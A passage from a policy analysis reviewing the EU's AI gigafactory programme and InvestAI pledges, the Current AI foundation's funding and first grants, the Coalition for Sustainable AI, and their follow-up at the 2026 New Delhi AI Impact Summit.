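The Commission's own promise of €50 billion is the fairer standard for judging the EU's contribution. Even if the next EU budget provides all the funding planned in the tender, the EU will spend €5 billion on gigafactories, a tenth of that promise. The other €45 billion would have to come from other AI spending, such as research grants and investment guarantees.

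Nobody seems to publish a running total for the remaining €170 billion. The French government did report how much of its €109 billion it considered secure, though its count may have been generous. InvestAI's private share started without a list of projects, so progress is hard to check. On paper, SoftBank's €75 billion pledge to France would cover half of the €150 billion, whether or not InvestAI influenced it.

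The larger figure has also begun to fall out of use. Stan reports that when Nokia and its partners announced their bid in November 2026, they described InvestAI as a plan to raise €30 billion.

### Independence from whom

Virkkunen defends the sites as a "strategic necessity". The Commission expects them, together with the existing AI factories, to more than double the EU's AI computing capacity. The tender's conditions are meant to keep that capacity under European control. A company or public body under EU control must lead each consortium, EU-based staff must run the critical systems, and operating data must stay in the EU. Each site should run on European software within four years of opening.

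The chips will be American at first. The Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm so that bidders can obtain them, following the EU's trade deal with the United States, according to CDE Almería's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity*. The letters make a shortage less likely, but they also confirm that Europe depends on American suppliers. European data rules would not help a gigafactory much if Washington restricted chip exports. The tender only encourages bidders to add European chips in the second phase, which is probably the most that could be expected, since no European company sells a comparable chip in such numbers.

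*The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026), an opinion piece from the European digital policy think tank Open Future, focuses more on the customers. Since public purchases cover only part of the cost, each site needs large private users from the start. The big American cloud providers are the companies most able to sign such large contracts, but the programme is supposed to reduce their dominance. The tender explicitly allows them as main customers and exempts the services they sell from the sovereignty conditions. Data-centre operators in Europe already often lease new capacity to Amazon, Microsoft and Google because those contracts bring a faster return.

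The tender includes safeguards. Bidders must explain how they will widen their customer base over time, and they must screen all users, including those who get capacity through cloud companies that resell it. A public oversight body must also approve access for foreign users who raise security concerns. These rules may keep out a hostile user, but they would not stop a site from becoming largely another American cloud region. Open Future has the better argument on this point, at least for the first years.

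Lockwood raises a different objection, that the gigafactories look more like a subsidy for private companies than a public resource. Bidders compete partly on what they charge for computing time, and EuroHPC expects large discounts in return for its long commitment. The EU will have bought something useful if the price is good and researchers and public bodies use the time, but paying for unused time would amount to a subsidy.

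More fundamentally, Open Future doubts whether Europe will need computing on this scale. By building first, the EU also pushes its AI developers towards models that require such sites. The 76 proposals, a response that von der Leyen called "overwhelming" in September 2025, came mostly from would-be builders, suppliers and investors, so they show interest in selling computing power rather than demand for it. The bids should contain better evidence of demand, because each group has to document its customers' interest, for example with letters of intent or signed contracts.

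## Current AI, the Coalition for Sustainable AI and the follow-up in New Delhi

Data centres account for nearly all the money in the French and European plans. But Martin Tisné, the founder of Current AI, thought the bottleneck for public-interest AI was data, not computing power (Kahn, 2025, *France, tech companies and philanthropies back $400 million foundation*). For example, much of the data for a model that could help cure cancer is not on the internet. Governments often hold such data, but outsiders can't easily use it.

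Current AI launched on 11 February 2025, the same day as InvestAI. MacArthur Foundation's *Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership* (2025) lists three aims for Current AI: widening access to good datasets in areas such as health and education, supporting open standards and tools, and making AI systems accountable by auditing them and giving the public a say in them.

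### Where the $400 million stands

France put in €100 million, according to The Next Web's *A $400M nonprofit backed by France and DeepMind*. That was about $103 million at the time of the summit, or a quarter of the first $400 million. The other main funders were Google, Salesforce, the Ford, MacArthur and McGovern foundations, and the AI Collaborative, which Tisné runs as part of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar's philanthropy. Eight more governments, including Germany, Kenya and Chile, promised support, but the launch announcement gives no amounts.

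Current AI started with $400 million, 16% of the $2.5 billion its founders wanted to raise over five years. In July 2025 Current AI (2025) put its backing at "over $400 million". The Next Web gave the same figure a year later, so any growth since the launch has been too small to change the reported total. To reach the goal by early 2030, Current AI would have to raise about $600 million a year from now on, 1.5 times its founding sum.

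Current AI has also spent little. An interim committee took over in May 2025, the search for a chief executive began that summer, and Ayah Bdeir started in the role in January 2026. Bdeir, an engineer from Beirut, had run AI strategy at Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser. The first grants followed in June 2026, when four organisations in Kenya, Lebanon and the Brazilian Amazon received $3.2 million, or 0.8% of the $400 million. Even if salaries and engineering cost several times as much as the grants, most of the money was still unspent. Some of it may not have arrived yet, since the $400 million is a total of commitments.

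When TechCrunch asked Bdeir whether $3.2 million could make a difference, she replied that judging everything by scale was how big technology companies think. In February she had argued nearly the opposite at a session in New Delhi, where she described the money and ambition of the dominant companies and warned that "if we don't match it, we don't really have a chance" (transcript in Digital Watch, *Inclusive AI*, 2026).

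Each answer fits part of Bdeir's programme. A modest grant can pay for a useful dataset in a language that has almost none. The first grants include datasets for more than 50 African languages, tools for auditing AI systems, and offline tools that keep Indigenous data inside the Amazon territory it comes from. But she also wants a complete open alternative to commercial AI, from chips to applications, which requires scale. An investment of $400 million would equip less than 10 MW of data centre capacity with new Nvidia chips at the price Doan and colleagues give, while Mistral alone has secured up to 200 MW at Fouju.

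Current AI tries to get around this by combining what its partners already have. In July 2026 it launched Alpha Chat, an open-source chatbot that ten organisations, including Hugging Face and Mozilla, assembled in seven weeks. Each contributed a part, such as a model, safety tools or computing power. Current AI has also agreed with Sakana AI, a Japanese company, to build open tools for the Japanese language and for communities that the large models serve poorly.

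This is a change from 2025, when Tisné described a foundation that would mainly make grants for datasets, small models and open-source software. Building products makes Current AI more visible, but it also puts it in competition with companies that already give away capable models. The grants look like the better use of a budget this size.

### A coalition without obligations

The Coalition for Sustainable AI has no budget of this kind. France launched it with the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies. It aims to reduce AI's environmental impact and promote AI that helps the environment.

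Companies, associations and research institutes join as members, while governments and international organisations join as supporters. All endorse a shared vision that commits them in general terms to using AI for the UN's climate and environmental goals. The Coalition for Sustainable AI describes the arrangement as "not binding". It has no legal status and asks for no financial commitment, according to its presentation for new members, *2026 New comers*.

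The organisers gave different figures for the number of partners at the launch. UNEP announced more than 100, while the French Ministry of Ecological Transition's *New Coalition aims to put Artificial Intelligence on a more sustainable path* (2025) lists 76 companies, institutes, investors and other bodies, ten governments and five international organisations, a total of 91. The same page quotes the minister, Agnès Pannier-Runacher, as saying "more than 80 members". Organisations were probably still signing up as the announcements went out, and the ministry updated its page ten days later. The list of founders is also uncertain. The Coalition for Sustainable AI's *Public consultation for the Indian AI Impact Summit 2026* calls India a founding supporter, but India is missing from the ministry's list.

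The founding members of the Coalition for Sustainable AI include Mistral, Nvidia and Bpifrance, three of the four partners in the Fouju campus, and Data4, which is developing Brookfield's French sites. The Shift Project, which warns about the growth of data centres, also joined. The big American cloud providers, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, were not among the founders.

By February 2026 the coalition had more than 220 members and the support of 15 governments and eight international organisations. The French minister for AI, Anne Le Hénanff, gave these figures in New Delhi, according to Digital Watch's *Smaller Footprint Bigger Impact Building Sustainable AI for the Future* (2026). Growth this fast is easier when joining is free, so the coalition's output is a better measure of its value.

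| Output | Who leads it | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Roadmap for measurement standards | The coalition, with the standards bodies ISO, ITU and IEEE | Second version in February 2026 |
| Observatory on energy and AI | International Energy Agency (IEA) | Online |
| Resilient AI Challenge | India, France and UNESCO | Launched in February 2026, winners due in July |
| Tideline challenge for coastal protection | French ecology ministry and partners | Launched in January 2026, finals due in June |
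| Guide to public purchasing of sustainable AI | The coalition | Planned for the second half of 2026 |
| Study of the environmental impact of language models | Resilio, a consultancy | Due in 2027 |

The roadmap is probably the most useful of these, because without a common method companies can report their models' energy use in ways that nobody can compare. More than 30 organisations wrote the first version for the Paris summit. It gives guidelines for assessing AI's environmental impact and identifies where the standards bodies could work together, but it is groundwork for standards and doesn't require anyone to measure anything.

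The observatory gathers data to help forecast how much electricity data centres and AI models will need. This is valuable, though the IEA deserves most of the credit. The coalition also publicises other people's projects in an online catalogue of 66 initiatives, of which 41 use AI for environmental purposes and only 25 try to reduce AI's own footprint.

In December 2025 the UN Environment Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI and the environment, proposed by Kenya. The coalition can claim some indirect credit because Kenya was one of its first supporters, though Kenya might well have proposed the resolution anyway.

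### The case for a voluntary body

The organisers wanted to avoid "a new layer of governance". Many groups were already working on AI and the environment, and the organisers feared these groups would duplicate each other's work. They also argue that companies have commercial reasons to cooperate, because electricity is scarce and grid connections are slow. Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, made a similar point in New Delhi when he compared AI companies to utilities. A company that turns electricity into answers earns more if it uses less electricity per answer.

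This is a good reason to expect more efficient models, but total consumption also depends on how much they are used. A company that halves the electricity it uses per answer will still use more in total if it sells three times as many answers. Data-centre developers in France, including several coalition members, keep reserving more grid capacity.

The voluntary approach is weakest on disclosure. Resilio's study is meant to assess the life cycle of large language models on up to 16 environmental indicators, but it depends on companies supplying data. The coalition's 2026 presentation listed only one confirmed participant, the cloud provider Exoscale. Others were still negotiating and may have joined since.

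A company can belong to the coalition for years without publishing any figures. Fewer companies would surely have joined a binding coalition, but the organisers could have asked for something small, such as publishing each member's yearly electricity use for AI.

### From Paris to New Delhi

India, which co-chaired the Paris summit, hosted the next one, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi. It ran from 16 to 21 February 2026, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026).

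The closing declaration in New Delhi had more signatories than the one in Paris. *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (The Week, 2026) counts 88 countries and international organisations. *AI Impact Summit 2026* (Bhavsar, 2026) reports that they included the United States and the United Kingdom, which had not signed in Paris. *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* (CADE) describes the declaration's principles as voluntary, which probably made it easier to sign.

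The New Delhi declaration has seven pillars, two of which continue work from Paris. One calls for wider access to AI resources, which is close to Current AI's purpose. The other, on resilient, innovative and efficient AI, takes up the theme of the Coalition for Sustainable AI. The remaining five cover economic growth and social good, security and trust, science, social empowerment, and skills. No pillar is about investment pledges, so France's €109 billion in pledges and InvestAI have no obvious successor in the declaration.

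India and France jointly led the summit's working group on resilience, innovation and efficiency. The shift away from the word "sustainable" reflects India's priorities. IndiaAI's *Resilience, Innovation, & Efficiency Working Group*, a page on the official summit site, argues that models that use huge amounts of electricity and water are unviable in many poorer countries. Efficiency therefore affects who can use AI at all, as well as emissions.

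Before the summit, *People, Planet, Progress*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, called for an agreement on international governance of AI's climate impact. The follow-up in New Delhi fell well short of that. It produced voluntary guiding principles that encourage countries to "consider" policies such as using public purchasing to favour efficient hardware and models.

France, India and UNESCO launched the Resilient AI Challenge at the coalition's session on 20 February. Contestants compress an existing AI model so that it needs less memory and energy. All entries for a given task start from the same model, so a team can't win simply by choosing a better one. They also run on the same infrastructure and compete on both accuracy and energy use. The three categories cover models that turn text, audio or images into text.

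### Suno Sutra, a device that works offline

Earlier the same day, Current AI presented its first joint product, a handheld device later called Suno Sutra. Current AI's partner on the device was Bhashini, the Indian government's language-technology programme. Abhishek Singh, the official who organised the summit, had asked Tisné what Current AI would do with its $400 million and suggested having something to show in New Delhi. Engineers built the prototype in five or six weeks.

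The demonstration used an application for people with impaired sight. A user takes a picture and asks a question about it aloud in any of 22 Indian languages. The device transcribes the speech and translates it into English. A language model then generates an answer from the question and the picture, and the device translates the answer back and reads it aloud. The device does all of this without an internet connection. On stage, it correctly named three brands of chocolate bar.

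Bhashini's engineers compressed the models to fit them onto such a small machine. Shalindra Pal Singh, a general manager at Bhashini, said that this had not reduced accuracy. That would be unusual, and a few questions on stage are not enough to confirm it. The translation into English is a more basic limitation. Bdeir wants to preserve cultures as well as languages, but a question in Hindi about a local custom would still reach the language model in English, and the translation could lose nuances. However, the design is open, so developers could replace that step when they have a good enough model for their own language.

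Bhashini contributed most of the language technology, and its own system was already handling about 15 million requests a day. Current AI mainly contributed the device and the decision to publish its design for others to use.

In New Delhi, the partners announced a competition to improve the device, with applications opening on 25 February, but the follow-up came later than planned. The Tribune's *Digital India BHASHINI Division, Current AI and Kalpa Impact launch VYOMA* reported the launch in early June. Twenty teams were to receive developer kits. Prizes were up to 8 million rupees, and government departments might adopt the winning applications, which would matter more for Suno Sutra than another prototype. The Coalition for Sustainable AI has also advertised the competition.

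### New pledges, and who checks the old ones

Investment pledges also accompanied the New Delhi summit. At an official pre-summit event in October 2025, Google announced a $15 billion AI hub in Visakhapatnam, a port city in Andhra Pradesh. Amazon had also announced its pledge to France before the Paris summit. Google named a city from the start, while the Emirati pledge to France initially had no site.

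Neither summit appears to have assigned anyone to check whether investors kept earlier promises. The main progress figures for the €109 billion come from the French government, which announced the total and has an interest in its success. The Cour des comptes can examine spending by the state, but not by Brookfield or an Emirati fund. EuroHPC's inspections will cover the gigafactories but not the rest of InvestAI.

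The format of the summits makes this worse, because each has a different host country, which gains more from announcing its own pledges than from examining its predecessor's. A public list of the investor, site and stage of delivery for every pledge would help, and each host could update it before handing over. This would need no new legal powers, since building permits and large grid connections usually leave public records. Switzerland hosts the next summit in 2027, the year Resilio's study of language models is due.
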